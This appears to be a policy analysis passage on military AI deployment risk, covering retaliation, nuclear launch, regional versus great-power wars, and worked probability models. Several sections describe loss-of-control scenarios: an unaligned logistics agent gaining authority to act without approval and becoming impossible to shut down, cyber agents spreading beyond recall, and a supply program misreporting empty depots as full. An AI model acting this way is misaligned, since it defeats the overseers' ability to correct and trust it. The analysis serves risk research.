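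Commanders may also be unable to tell which systems are unreliable, in which case their preference for reliable weapons offers little protection. Operators can in principle check the answers of a system that identifies tanks in photographs and retrain it, as *From Reliability to Fit* explains, but the usual indicators of trustworthiness help least when AI generates plans or predictions. An analysis on The Republic of Agora (2025) warned that the US Defense Department was not on course to develop the tools it would need to predict the effects of sensitive combat decisions made by AI.

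### Retaliation in kind

A great power that uses a dangerous system against another great power has to expect retaliation in kind, whereas a weak regional opponent may be unable to respond that way. Fear of retaliation is a common explanation for why the main powers in Europe did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Kempkey and colleagues credit the absence of direct superpower war during the Cold War partly to nuclear red lines that both sides recognised.

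The earlier example of two evenly matched rivals shows how strong this deterrent could be. A side's expected harm was 250 if both held back, 323 if both deployed and 240 if it deployed alone. Suppose the rival will hold back unless provoked, and p is the probability that it cannot or will not respond. Deploying pays only if

240p + 323(1 − p) < 250

which requires p to be above about 88%. A government might be that confident about a poor regional opponent, but hardly about a great power with its own AI laboratories.

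A rival can deter a stronger country without equal forces, at least with nuclear weapons. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). But the same article suggests that policymakers equate falling behind in AI with losing all ability to act. A leader who believes this would not expect a weaker rival's AI to be much of a threat.

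Deterrence also requires each side to notice what the other has done. Gas causes recognisable injuries, but a drone that attacks on its own looks the same as one piloted from the ground, and the difference may be a software setting that satellite images cannot show. A government might therefore hope to deploy autonomous drones without provoking a response. It might also mistake an enemy's remotely piloted attack for an autonomous one and deploy its own autonomous drones in retaliation. The victim of a cyber agent may also need weeks to work out who released it.

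The threat of retaliation in kind is likely to make governments cautious with systems whose use everyone would recognise, but much less so with systems they can use discreetly.

### Leaders and the nuclear decision

Leaders tend to make decisions themselves in a grave crisis. The AI Frontiers article, a guest commentary published in June 2026, applies this to nuclear launch. It responds to a widely reported King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The author doubts that any government would let a model decide whether to launch.

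Some of the reasons are technical. An enemy could try to manipulate the information a launch system receives, and engineers have found it very hard to make AI robust against such attacks. There is also no training data on fighting a nuclear war. American law and a 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi also favour human control. The author admits, however, that technology may improve and that governments can change or ignore laws.

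The political reasons may last longer. Political leaders usually trust their own judgment, and the author doubts that they would let an AI choose a Supreme Court nominee, let alone decide on a nuclear strike. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time", so a president who proposed to automate the launch decision could expect a public outcry. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch.

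Armed forces also have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets and used AI to track targets that moved and hid. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The study is weak evidence, because a government would be unlikely to advertise such a project.

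Together these reasons make a convincing case that a leader who is alive, informed and in contact with his forces will not hand the decision to a machine. But automatic retaliation is meant for a leader who expects to be dead, uninformed or cut off from them. A dictator who refuses to share power gives up none of it by ordering a machine to retaliate after his death, and he has more reason to fear a surprise attack on his headquarters in a great-power war than in a regional one. The claim that "no government" would hand over the decision also has to hold for all nine states with nuclear weapons. If each had a 95% chance of keeping humans in charge, independently of the others, the chance that all nine would do so would be only 63%.

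The argument also depends on the importance of a decision rather than the size of the war. In a great-power war, a president would insist on making a few decisions but could not make the vast number of others. Ten thousand targets in four weeks is one every four minutes, day and night. Leaders could tightly control nuclear weapons while their armies delegated more and more other decisions.

The author does not conclude that AI leaves nuclear risk unchanged, and describes three ways in which it could make people more likely to start a nuclear war:

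- Arms racing. Governments believe that AI may give the leader a permanent advantage, so each advance by one of them frightens the others.
- Miscalculation. AI can produce convincing deceptions and make errors of its own, and leaders may misunderstand it. Before the First World War, leaders wrongly believed that new technology favoured the attacker, and many people now believe the same about AI.
- Machine speed. Hypersonic weapons with AI-enabled guidance can manoeuvre around sensors, which could shorten the time to assess an attack from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

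Having less time to decide matters because people under pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first few days but had time to discard them.

These concessions matter because a warning system whose errors could trigger nuclear use is dangerous even if a president makes the final decision. A government could therefore keep every launch decision in human hands and still have deployed a dangerous system.

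### The value of human judgment

Lindsay's earlier work with the economist Avi Goldfarb gives armies a reason to keep people involved in less momentous decisions too. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI makes humans more important in war. They set out the reasoning in an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), which divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from available data, and judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. An AI system might estimate an 80% chance that a building is an enemy headquarters, but somebody still has to decide how many civilian deaths would be too many.

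Machine learning has made predictions easier to produce, which increases the need for human judgment, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. An army with more predictions needs more people who can decide which ones matter and notice when they no longer fit the situation. A clever enemy adds to this work by poisoning the data or changing tactics so that the AI faces situations unlike those in its training. Replacing officers with AI would therefore weaken an army, and the army would have the most reason to avoid that mistake in a war it had to win.

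Goldfarb and Lindsay do not expect people to have the advantage in every task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Easily defined judgment** | Machines do well (logistics) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence and planning) | People do better (strategy and command) |

The upper right cell is the most worrying, because someone can define the goal precisely enough to automate the task but the data are too poor for the machine to do it well. Automatic retaliation belongs there. A leader can specify years in advance that the system should strike back if the capital is destroyed, but no system has ever observed the event it must recognise.

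Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge that concentrating decisions at the top becomes more attractive when judgment is defined in advance. In their words, "The commander commands, and the machines faithfully execute." This counts against the claim that leaders who want control will resist automation, because a leader who distrusts his generals may prefer a machine that follows his instructions to an officer who might refuse.

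Their argument also concerns what would make an army effective, and Kuo's cases show that armies can get this wrong for years. The idea has support inside the US military. The foreword to Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, says that advantage will come from systems that preserve human responsibility and reveal uncertainty, rather than from replacing military judgment with faster computation. But good judgment may be scarce when an army most needs it, because experienced officers die or wear out in a long war. Kempkey and colleagues expect fragile states in prolonged conflicts to be tempted to replace people with AI in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. If so, a regional war could bring more delegation than a great-power war between states with large reserves of trained staff, which would make the bracket in the formula negative.

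The 2020 essay attributed recent progress in AI to better prediction rather than to any advance toward a general artificial mind. General agents that plan and carry out long tasks blur the distinction between prediction and judgment, because such tasks require many small judgments. An agent may make these badly, but an army could still find it convenient to leave them to the agent.

### Different predictions for different systems

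The table applies the four arguments to the classes of dangerous system.

| | Reliability | Retaliation | Leaders' control | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons in large numbers | Caution at first, less as engineers fix faults | Little effect, since autonomy is hard to see | Little effect, since there are too many decisions | Caution near civilians, less at sea |
| AI in command and nuclear warning | Caution only if officers can detect errors | Little effect, since the enemy cannot see it | Leaders decide but rely on its information | Use alongside officers |
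| Automatic retaliation | Strong caution, since no realistic test exists | Mixed, since it is itself a threat to retaliate | Strong caution unless leaders fear a surprise attack | Little effect if leaders decide in advance |
| General agents with military powers | Caution if failures could spread to friendly networks | Some caution if victims can identify the attacker | Strong for command of forces, weak for cyberattacks | Strong for strategy, weak for narrow technical tasks |

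The case is strongest for an ordinary nuclear launch decision, because there is only one, the leader badly wants to make it, and a machine would add little in most circumstances. The case is much weaker for drones, because a war involves thousands of small attacks, the failure of one drone matters little, and the army can learn from it by the next morning.

It is less clear whether restraint would hold for cyber agents. Commanders have reason to worry about an agent that could spread beyond recall and damage their own networks. But a small unit can release one in secret without involving the head of state, and an agent that behaved well on a test network may seem more dependable than it is. Slow adoption could keep general agents out of a war for a while, though a long war would give armies time to adopt them. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* warns against equating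 a technical breakthrough with government adoption, and the history of military innovation supports that warning.

AI is probably most dangerous in combination with nuclear weapons, so restraint may be strongest where its failure would be worst. But restraint is much weaker for the warning systems that inform a launch order than for the order itself.

### Evidence against the view

Non-use alone is weak evidence for this view, since the system may not work. The strongest evidence against it would be a great power that kept a working system out of a small war and then used it in a larger one without making it safer. If test records showed that commanders accepted a 10% failure rate in the small war and a 30% rate in the large one, they would have become less careful as the stakes rose. If engineers had cut the failure rate to 3% in the meantime, the same deployment would not count against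 the view.

For nuclear weapons, the view would be seriously weakened if governments gave machines more authority to launch as a crisis grew worse. It would also be weakened if a great power openly used a dangerous system against a rival that could obviously respond in kind. Evidence for the view would include a government using an autonomous system freely against a weak opponent, then withdrawing it when a stronger one joined the war.

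## The view that a wider war adds little to the danger

Governments might deploy dangerous military AI without a great-power war. A regional war might put enough pressure on them to do so, and so might rivalry in peacetime.

### How a regional war could lead to loss of control

Kempkey and colleagues make the fullest case for worrying about smaller wars. The common assumption is that these wars add much less to catastrophic risk than great-power war does. They test this against the alternative that the two contributions are within a factor of ten of each other. They consider three ways smaller wars could add to the risk: by leading to great-power war, by making catastrophic terrorism more harmful, and by making loss of control over AI more harmful.

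For each, they trace a causal chain from war to harm, divide it into factors where the evidence allows, and judge from past cases and published research whether smaller wars would raise or lower each factor. They borrow their vocabulary from British intelligence, in which "likely or probable" means roughly 55–75%, although "somewhat likely", one of their most common verdicts, is not on the British scale. The percentages express confidence that a factor will rise, not how far it will rise, so a factor that is "highly likely" to rise might hardly change.

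Kempkey and colleagues' hypothesis about loss of control has three steps, starting with pressure to deploy. Suppose an army in the third year of a regional war wants an AI agent to run its supply lines. Making sure the agent's objectives match the army's would take months, but the front is collapsing now, so the army installs the agent without that work. They use "deployment" to mean integrating AI into command, logistics or intelligence in this way, which goes much deeper than launching a drone.

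Next, as staff officers die or leave, the army lets the agent read secret communications, then issue orders, then act without approval. Each new power lets a badly aligned agent do more harm, and once nobody has to approve its actions, people may also take longer to notice that something is wrong.

Finally, the war makes a failure harder to deal with. Outsiders have little reliable information from the war zone, so they may not notice it. If they do, they may be unable to tell whether the AI, a human mistake or the enemy caused it. Even when the cause is clear, there may be nobody with both the authority and the physical access to shut the system down. An army that has rebuilt its logistics around an AI agent can't easily remove it, and systems belonging to several armies may interact in ways that no test of a single system would reveal.

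Kempkey and colleagues have doubts about every step of their own argument. Haste is a reason to skip safety work only if that work slows deployment or makes the AI less capable, and these effects may be small. People at war may fear an unpredictable system more than delay. AI could also strengthen a weak government by improving its records and reducing corruption, and satellite images could make a war zone easier to watch. The argument assumes that the parties can get highly capable AI, perhaps from models that anyone can download, and Kempkey and colleagues do not forecast when that will happen. They call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses and treat it as a priority for research rather than a finding.

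The assumption about access may be stricter than necessary. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. That requires a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and a system far less capable than a superintelligence can break the loop. A mediocre supply program that reports empty depots as full would break it. But the paper also points out that losing control at one level need not mean losing it at a higher one. The army with the empty depots might lose the war without putting anyone outside the region in danger. If weaker systems can cause loss of control, it is easier to imagine in a regional war, but also less likely to end in an existential catastrophe.

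### Many small wars against one large one

Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that a regional war is more dangerous than peace. How much a wider war adds to the danger depends on how a regional war compares with a great-power war, and Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate the risk from great-power war or claim any ratio between the two. They conclude that the burden of argument should shift to those who think smaller wars matter little. That seems fair for the path to great-power war but less justified for loss of control, because time pressure, exhausted staff and interacting AI systems would also be present in a great-power war, probably to a greater degree.

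Regional wars do have one clear claim to importance, which is that there are many more of them. Suppose ten break out over some period, with the invented probabilities from the first section: a 5% chance that each one widens, a 10% chance of deployment in a war that stays regional and a 50% chance in a great-power war. The expected number of regional wars with a deployment is

10 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.95

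and the expected number of great-power wars with a deployment is

10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25

If all deployments were equally dangerous, regional wars would account for almost four times as much of the risk as great-power wars. The two would contribute equally if a deployment in a great-power war were 3.8 times as dangerous as one in a regional war. If it were 38 times as dangerous, regional wars would contribute a tenth as much as great-power wars, which is the edge of the range that Kempkey and colleagues want people to take seriously. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which systems armies use in regional wars.

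The number of wars may not stay fixed either. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argued that autonomous weapons make war politically easier, because a government that sends machines loses fewer of its own soldiers. They expected more attacks on weak countries and more limited clashes between strong ones, some of which could escalate, even if the weapons worked perfectly and killed no more civilians than soldiers do.

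### Rivalry without a war

A blunt official statement supports the view that peacetime rivalry already creates much of the danger. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the US military. As quoted by Lawfare, he said that military AI was going to be a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A leader who accepts a dangerous system to avoid defeat in war reasons the same way, but the defeat Hegseth has in mind is falling behind a rival.

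The memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, required the leading projects to report progress every month and give a first demonstration within six months. It gave every military department and combatant command 30 days to name at least three more projects to follow. In remarks reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth promised a "wartime approach" to people and policies that got in the way. He listed testing and evaluation among the barriers that the department would now treat as operational risks.

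A race to build advanced AI can add to the danger without any fighting. Rendall and colleagues explain that building AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race leaves less time for safety research and draws money and people away from it. A race also makes the United States and China less willing to work together on safety, and its secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

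A race might conceivably improve safety if the leader used its advantage well. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave room to slow down at the critical moment and work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed the government would want to use its lead this way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. The models of racing described earlier support Aschenbrenner to some extent, since a large enough lead can make it rational to take full precautions. But a government that measures success by speed may not notice when its lead is large enough to do so.

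However, a military can call for faster AI adoption without deploying a dangerous system. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Unveils AI Acceleration Strategy*, the plans include giving all department personnel access to generative AI and using agents to modernise internal workflows. An agent that processes travel claims, for example, has few military powers. The strategy's "Swarm Forge" project, which tests new ways of fighting with AI, is closer to the dangerous military systems this report covers.

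A later Trump memo on AI and national security set a stricter standard than Hegseth's remark suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that the memo requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and makes this a condition of contracts. A department that enforced the standard would have to reject some imperfectly aligned systems. But the memo also moved testing from a civilian standards body into the national security agencies, so the people who decide whether a system is ready may work closely with the people under pressure to deploy quickly.

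### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at CNAS, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race. He reasoned that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon that rivals can count, and that growth in military spending on it was far below the abnormal rates that mark an arms race. He thought the competition looked more like an ordinary security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. He still held this view in a later interview with Rodriguez, where he said that AI accounts for about 1% of the US defence budget and described an "adoption competition" over which military's culture can best absorb the technology.

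This is a good objection to the claim that governments are spending heavily on military AI to outbuild each other, but a much weaker one to the claim that rivalry leads them to cut corners, because skipping a test requires no extra spending. Scharre himself warned in 2021 that competitors who believed they were in an arms race might cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

His preferred label, an adoption competition, may even strengthen the case that peacetime rivalry is enough to create the danger, because countries can win such a competition only by putting systems to use, whereas they can run an arms race just by stockpiling weapons. Hegseth's plan fits the label well, since it required officials to define metrics for "AI deployment velocity" and report on them every month.

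CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* argues that the leading AI companies are pursuing profit rather than building weapons. They might therefore release risky general-purpose systems to gain market share even if the United States and China were on excellent terms. But only a government can give an AI agent authority over an army, and its reasons for doing so may change when a war starts.

For this reason, peacetime rivalry alone does not show that a wider war would add little to the danger. Rivalry can fill an army's networks with capable agents that still need an officer's approval to act, and in a war a government could remove that requirement overnight by changing the settings. Suppose rivalry makes such agents available everywhere, but governments would remove the approval requirement only if they faced defeat by another great power. Widening the war would then add more to the danger than it would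 have without the rivalry, because the systems would already be installed.

### Which systems appear without a great-power war

The table gives a rough judgement for each class of dangerous system.

| | Regional war | Peacetime rivalry | What a great-power war could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons in large numbers | Already brings partly autonomous drones | Pays for development and tests | Far greater numbers and less supervision |
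| AI in command and nuclear warning | Brings targeting and intelligence tools | Could bring nuclear warning tools too | Less time to question a warning |
| Automatic retaliation | Unlikely except between nuclear-armed states | Has a Cold War precedent | A reason to switch it on |
| General agents with military powers | Limited by access to capable AI | Installs agents and may use them in cyberspace | Authority to act without approval |

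Small wars have so far led mostly to the deployment of cheaper AI weapons. Kempkey and colleagues report that by 2025 Ukrainian units were using groups of drones that coordinated an attack among themselves after a person had chosen the target, but that nobody had observed a swarm choosing its own targets in combat. Such weapons probably could not directly cause a global catastrophe, so the regional deployments in the calculation above may be numerous but much less dangerous than the average deployment in a great-power war.

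That conclusion is weaker when a great power fights in the regional war. It can use its own best systems, and it has less reason to fear retaliation from a small opponent. A nuclear-armed regional power might also automate its nuclear warning or retaliation without help from a great power.

Peacetime rivalry is a more likely source of the worst class of systems. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and the Soviet Union built it without fighting the United States. This one precedent in four decades of rivalry shows that such systems can arise without a great-power war, though not that peacetime competition usually leads to them.

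Cyber agents could provide a more current example, and for them the view that a wider war adds little to the danger is quite plausible. According to Rodriguez, Scharre expects AI adoption to be fastest and most dangerous in cyberwarfare, because cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed and logistics do not slow it down. States attack each other's networks in peacetime, so a government could release an agent against another great power without either considering itself at war.

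### Early use and later wars

Small wars also affect what armies are able and willing to do in larger ones. The United States captured an Iranian Shahed attack drone, copied it and fielded the copy as LUCAS, so a regional power's weapon ended up in a great power's arsenal. Kempkey and colleagues describe similar exchanges among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but they leave open whether this makes great-power war more likely.

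So far, armed groups outside governments have mostly gained human skills from these wars, such as how to fly a drone past jamming, rather than advanced AI. They could later acquire AI through the same routes, though an AI agent that depends on a large data centre is harder to smuggle than a drone.

Early use also weakens norms. Kempkey and colleagues worry that states will come to see autonomous attacks as normal if armies first carry them out in wars where no clear rule forbids them. An officer who proposes such attacks in a war over Taiwan could then cite years of precedent. Kempkey and colleagues accept that norms sometimes survive being broken, and a precedent for one weapon may not extend to a very different one. People who are used to drones that pick out tanks may still be horrified by a machine that can launch nuclear missiles.

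But a promise can also lose its meaning without anyone breaking it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observed that "human in the loop" had once suggested a person controlling a weapon remotely, but was coming to mean a person who presses a button with little idea of what the machine is doing or why. Governments use the same language about nuclear weapons. If officers learn from ten years of drone warfare that approving a machine's recommendation counts as human control, a government could keep its promise about nuclear launch and still leave the real decision to a machine.

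If early use makes deployment more likely by the same amount in both kinds of war, it raises the total risk without changing how much widening adds. Suppose it raises the chance of deployment from 10% to 40% in a regional war and from 50% to 80% in a great-power war, with a 5% chance of widening and a 1% chance of catastrophe as before. The total risk rises from 12 to 42 in 10,000, but widening still adds only 2 in 10,000. If early use affected only the great powers, widening would add 3.5 in 10,000.

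An obvious disaster in a small war could have the opposite effect. If an agent wrecked the networks of the army that released it, other governments might lock down their own agents, and the chance of deployment in a great-power war might fall from 50% to 20%. Widening the war would then add only 0.5 in 10,000 to the risk. But other governments would have to find out what happened and blame the agent, and a war zone makes both difficult.

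## How often regional wars draw in the great powers, and what AI changes

The examples so far have used an invented 5% chance that a regional war widens. The record since 1945 is a rough check on this figure, because the great powers have had many opportunities to fight each other over smaller wars. It is harder to say whether AI makes regional wars more likely to widen, because most of the evidence comes from simulations.

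### Model A and its figures

Kempkey and colleagues call their breakdown of this risk Model A. In full it is

R_NGPC × R_inv × R_esc × (1 − R_de)

R_NGPC is the rate at which non-great-power conflicts break out. It covers only wars that great powers might plausibly join, for instance because an ally or a valuable resource is involved. R_inv is the chance that great powers take opposing sides, even if only by sending weapons or advisers. R_esc is the chance that their involvement leads to a direct confrontation, and R_de is the chance that diplomacy or restraint then defuses it. Escalation and de-escalation need separate terms because both can be strong at once, as they were in the Cuban missile crisis.

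Kempkey and colleagues cite published figures that bear on the first three terms.

| Term | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of smaller wars | 61 in 2024 | Active conflicts with a government on at least one side |
| Great-power involvement | 23–30%, or about 75% | How often states honoured their alliances |
| Escalation | 41.4% of 58 cases | How often a commitment to defend an ally failed to stop an adversary |
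| Failure to de-escalate | None | |

The count of 61 conflicts comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program and was the highest since its records began in 1946. But it includes civil wars that no great power has any interest in joining, and it covers wars in progress rather than new ones.

The two alliance figures differ because researchers used different tests. Two studies from 1980 checked states' actions against all their treaty obligations and found that they honoured 23–30%. A study from 2000 looked at the specific military promises in each treaty and found a rate of about 75%. If a treaty promises help only against one named enemy, an ally that stays out of a war with a different country has not broken its promise. Even the higher figure could understate how reliable alliances are, because an attacker will prefer victims whose allies it expects to stay out.

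The 41.4% figure comes from a study by the political scientist Paul Huth, in which deterrence failed in 24 of 58 cases. Huth counted deterrence as having failed if the adversary escalated anyway. A failure did not necessarily mean that two great powers fought, since the defender could still back down.

With the higher alliance figure, multiplying these numbers gives an absurd 19 or so great-power confrontations a year (61 × 0.75 × 0.414). For that to produce only one great-power war in 80 years, the chance of failing to de-escalate would have to be about 1 in 1,500. Using that number for the last term would mean deriving it from the known outcome rather than from evidence about diplomacy. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the Cold War's peaceful record to a high rate of de-escalation, and they may be right. But until someone measures that rate separately, it can offset any error in the other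 terms.

Even averages taken from the right wars can understate the risk if a few wars are much more dangerous than the rest. Suppose that 95 out of 100 wars have a 20% chance of great-power involvement and, if that happens, a 1% chance of a confrontation. The other five have a 90% chance of involvement and a 20% chance of a confrontation. The expected number of confrontations is 1.09, and the five dangerous wars account for 0.9 of it. Multiplying the average chance of involvement by the average chance of a confrontation gives only 0.46 for the 100 wars. This is a good reason to apply Model A to particular pairs of states, as Kempkey and colleagues advise. They cite research showing that about 5% of pairs account for a disproportionate share of international conflict.

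The terms also affect each other. Great powers often use proxies to deny responsibility and avoid a direct clash, so more involvement may come with less escalation. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022, and its confrontation with NATO became much worse after Russia invaded openly.

Smaller wars could also make great-power war more likely without spreading. Kempkey and colleagues' Model B covers this by multiplying three numbers: the normal rate of great-power crises, the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and an "instability effect" from smaller wars. An instability effect of 1 means that smaller wars make no difference. If the chance of great-power war were otherwise 1% a year, an effect of 1.2 would add 0.2 percentage points. Kempkey and colleagues judge that the effect is probably above 1 but do not estimate its size. Smaller wars might raise the risk by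 unsettling alliances. For example, Azerbaijan attacked Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023 while Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Armenia, which had relied on Russian protection, then turned towards the West.

### Forty wars without a superpower war

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposing sides in dozens of wars, and Kempkey and colleagues report that none became a direct war between the two. Suppose there were 40 such wars (an invented count) and that each had the same chance p of becoming a superpower war, independently of the others. The chance that none did is

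(1 − p)^40

The chance of 40 regional wars without a superpower war falls to 5% when p, the chance that any one of them leads to a superpower war, is 7.2%. A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of wars, gives 7.5%. If p had been much higher, the absence of a superpower war would have been surprisingly lucky. At p = 5%, the figure used in the earlier examples, the chance of no superpower war is 13%, so the record does not rule that figure out.

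One simple way to get a best guess, rather than an upper bound, from a record of zero is Laplace's rule of succession. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, which gives 1/42, or 2.4%.

The wars were probably not independent, because the same two governments managed all of them and learned from each crisis. If the 40 wars amounted to only ten independent tests, the upper bound would rise to 26%.

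Kempkey and colleagues argue that the danger was high throughout and that the superpowers managed it, sometimes only barely. American forces went on heightened alert during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. At Malmstrom Air Force Base, where the Air Force had rushed new missiles into service, a single crew could for a time physically have launched them without authorisation. Leaders usually had hours to decide, and because patrons controlled their proxies only loosely, they could disown what the proxies had done. Kempkey and colleagues doubt that these safeguards would work as well in a war fought with AI.

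### How to count Korea

Kempkey and colleagues describe the Korean War as the closest call, but it was arguably a great-power war, because Chinese and American troops fought each other directly for more than two and a half years.

Whether the Korean War was a great-power war depends partly on whether China was a great power. In 1950 the People's Republic was a year old, had no nuclear weapons and could not have fought a war far from its borders. But the lists that political scientists commonly use include China as a great power from about that time, and it fought the United States to a standstill.

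Soviet pilots fought American pilots over Korea, and both governments kept it secret. The count of zero wars between the superpowers during the Cold War is therefore correct only if such a war has to be larger or more open than that.

Counting Korea as one case of widening among the 40 wars roughly doubles the best guess.

| | Simple rate | Laplace's rule | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea does not count | 0% | 2.4% | 7.2% |
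| Korea counts | 2.5% | 4.8% | 11.3% |

However, counting Korea also changes what widening means for the rest of the product. The American government was not fighting for its own survival there, so it had less reason to take desperate risks than it would have had in a war for national survival. A broad definition of widening makes it more likely but lowers the average stakes. Suppose a regional war has a 4% chance of becoming a limited great-power war like Korea and a 1% chance of becoming an unlimited one. The chance that somebody deploys a dangerous system is 10% in the regional war, 20% in the limited one and 80% in the unlimited one. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, the added risk is

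[0.04 × (0.2 − 0.1) + 0.01 × (0.8 − 0.1)] × 0.01

or 1.1 in 10,000. The unlimited war is a quarter as likely as the limited one, yet it accounts for nearly two thirds of the added risk.

### Longer records and forecasts

Earlier history includes more great-power wars, but the result depends on which ones count. Between 1815 and 1945 the European great powers fought each other in the Crimean War, three wars over the unification of Italy and Germany, and both world wars, an average of one war every 22 years. If wars had continued to break out at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 81 years since 1945 would be about 2%, so something probably changed. If only the two world wars count, the chance of a gap that long is 29%, and luck could explain it.

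The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that war is not dying out. He found no long-term decline in how deadly wars become once they start, although states started fewer of them after the Cold War. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the lull in large wars would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out statistically from earlier patterns. Stephen Clare concluded in his 80,000 Hours profile on great-power conflict that nobody can rule out another great-power war this century.

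Some forecasters are much more pessimistic than the record since 1945 suggests. In a survey that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published in early 2025, about 40% of the experts expected a world war within ten years. That 40% is a share of experts, not a probability, since an expert who answered "yes" might be 55% or 95% sure. A 40% chance over ten years would be about 5% a year, close to the rate of great-power wars between 1815 and 1945. One war since 1945, if Korea counts, gives a rate of about 1.2% a year.

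These estimates cover every route to a great-power war, including disputes unrelated to any regional war, so they set an upper limit on the chance that a regional war will widen into one. If the total risk is 1.2% a year and five regional wars at a time have rival great powers backing them, each would have on average about a 0.24% chance of widening per year, or 1.2% over five years, even if every great-power war began this way. A 5% chance therefore looks too high for a typical regional war, though it is plausible for an unusually dangerous one.

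### Where a war could widen now

The most dangerous current disputes have different routes to a great-power war.

| War or dispute | Possible route to great-power war | What has prevented it so far |
|---|---|---|
| South China Sea | A clash between China and the Philippines brings in the United States by treaty | China has used pressure short of open attack |
| Taiwan | The United States defends Taiwan against China | China has not attacked |
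| India and Pakistan | China and the United States support opposite sides | The 2025 fighting ended in a ceasefire |
| Ukraine | NATO forces clash with Russian ones | NATO has sent weapons but not joined the fighting |
| Iran | Russia or China defends Iran against American forces | Neither has joined the fighting |

Kempkey and colleagues consider the South China Sea the most acute case. Chinese ships harass Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal, and a death there could lead the Philippines to invoke its defence treaty with the United States. China is already a party to the dispute, so only one more great power would have to join. The same is true of Taiwan, although the United States has no treaty obligation to fight for it. If American forces joined on the first day, a war over Taiwan would have almost no regional stage, and Model A would be of little use.

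A war between India and Pakistan is further from a great-power war in one respect, because two outside powers would have to join. But both countries have nuclear weapons, so a war between them could be catastrophic even if no other country joined. Sudan's civil war also has outside backers on opposing sides, with at least six foreign states giving material support. A Russian naval base at Port Sudan would bring Russian warships close to American ones in the Red Sea.

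In Ukraine and Iran, a great power has fought a regional opponent without another great power joining in. These two wars are mildly reassuring about the risk of a wider war, but each month of fighting does not count as separate evidence, because the same governments have repeatedly made the same choice and could change their minds.

### Escalation at machine speed

*When Speed Kills* (2019), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, discusses the dangers of fast autonomous weapons. Kempkey and colleagues cite it for the concern that machines could leave people too little time to calm a crisis. In the extreme version, a "flash war", automated systems start fighting before anyone can stop them. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes this as a common fear about military AI.

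High speed makes a spiral of escalation harder to stop, but it does not create one unless the responses grow. In a simple model, two automated systems respond to each other, and each response is k times as forceful as the last. After n responses, the force has grown by a factor of k^n. If k is 1.1 and the systems respond once a second, the force is about 300 times greater after a minute. If people made the same decisions once a day, it would take two months to reach that point, and somebody would probably notice and intervene. If k is 0.9, the automated exchange dies away within a minute.

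Nobody knows what k would be for real military systems. According to AI Frontiers, rival military AI systems will probably meet for the first time in a real confrontation, because no country wants to reveal what its systems can do. Each side's designers could test for k by running their system against copies of itself and still be wrong about the enemy's system.

RAND, an American research organisation, examined the problem in a wargame with human players and imagined autonomous forces. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) concluded that the speed of machine decisions could cause unintended escalation. They also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. A commander might withdraw ships to calm a crisis, for example, and an enemy's system might classify the movement as preparation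 for an attack. Because people had to imagine how the machines would behave, the game could suggest ways for a war to start but not how often wars would start in those ways. RAND recommended more wargames and asked planners to assess new systems for their potential to escalate a conflict.

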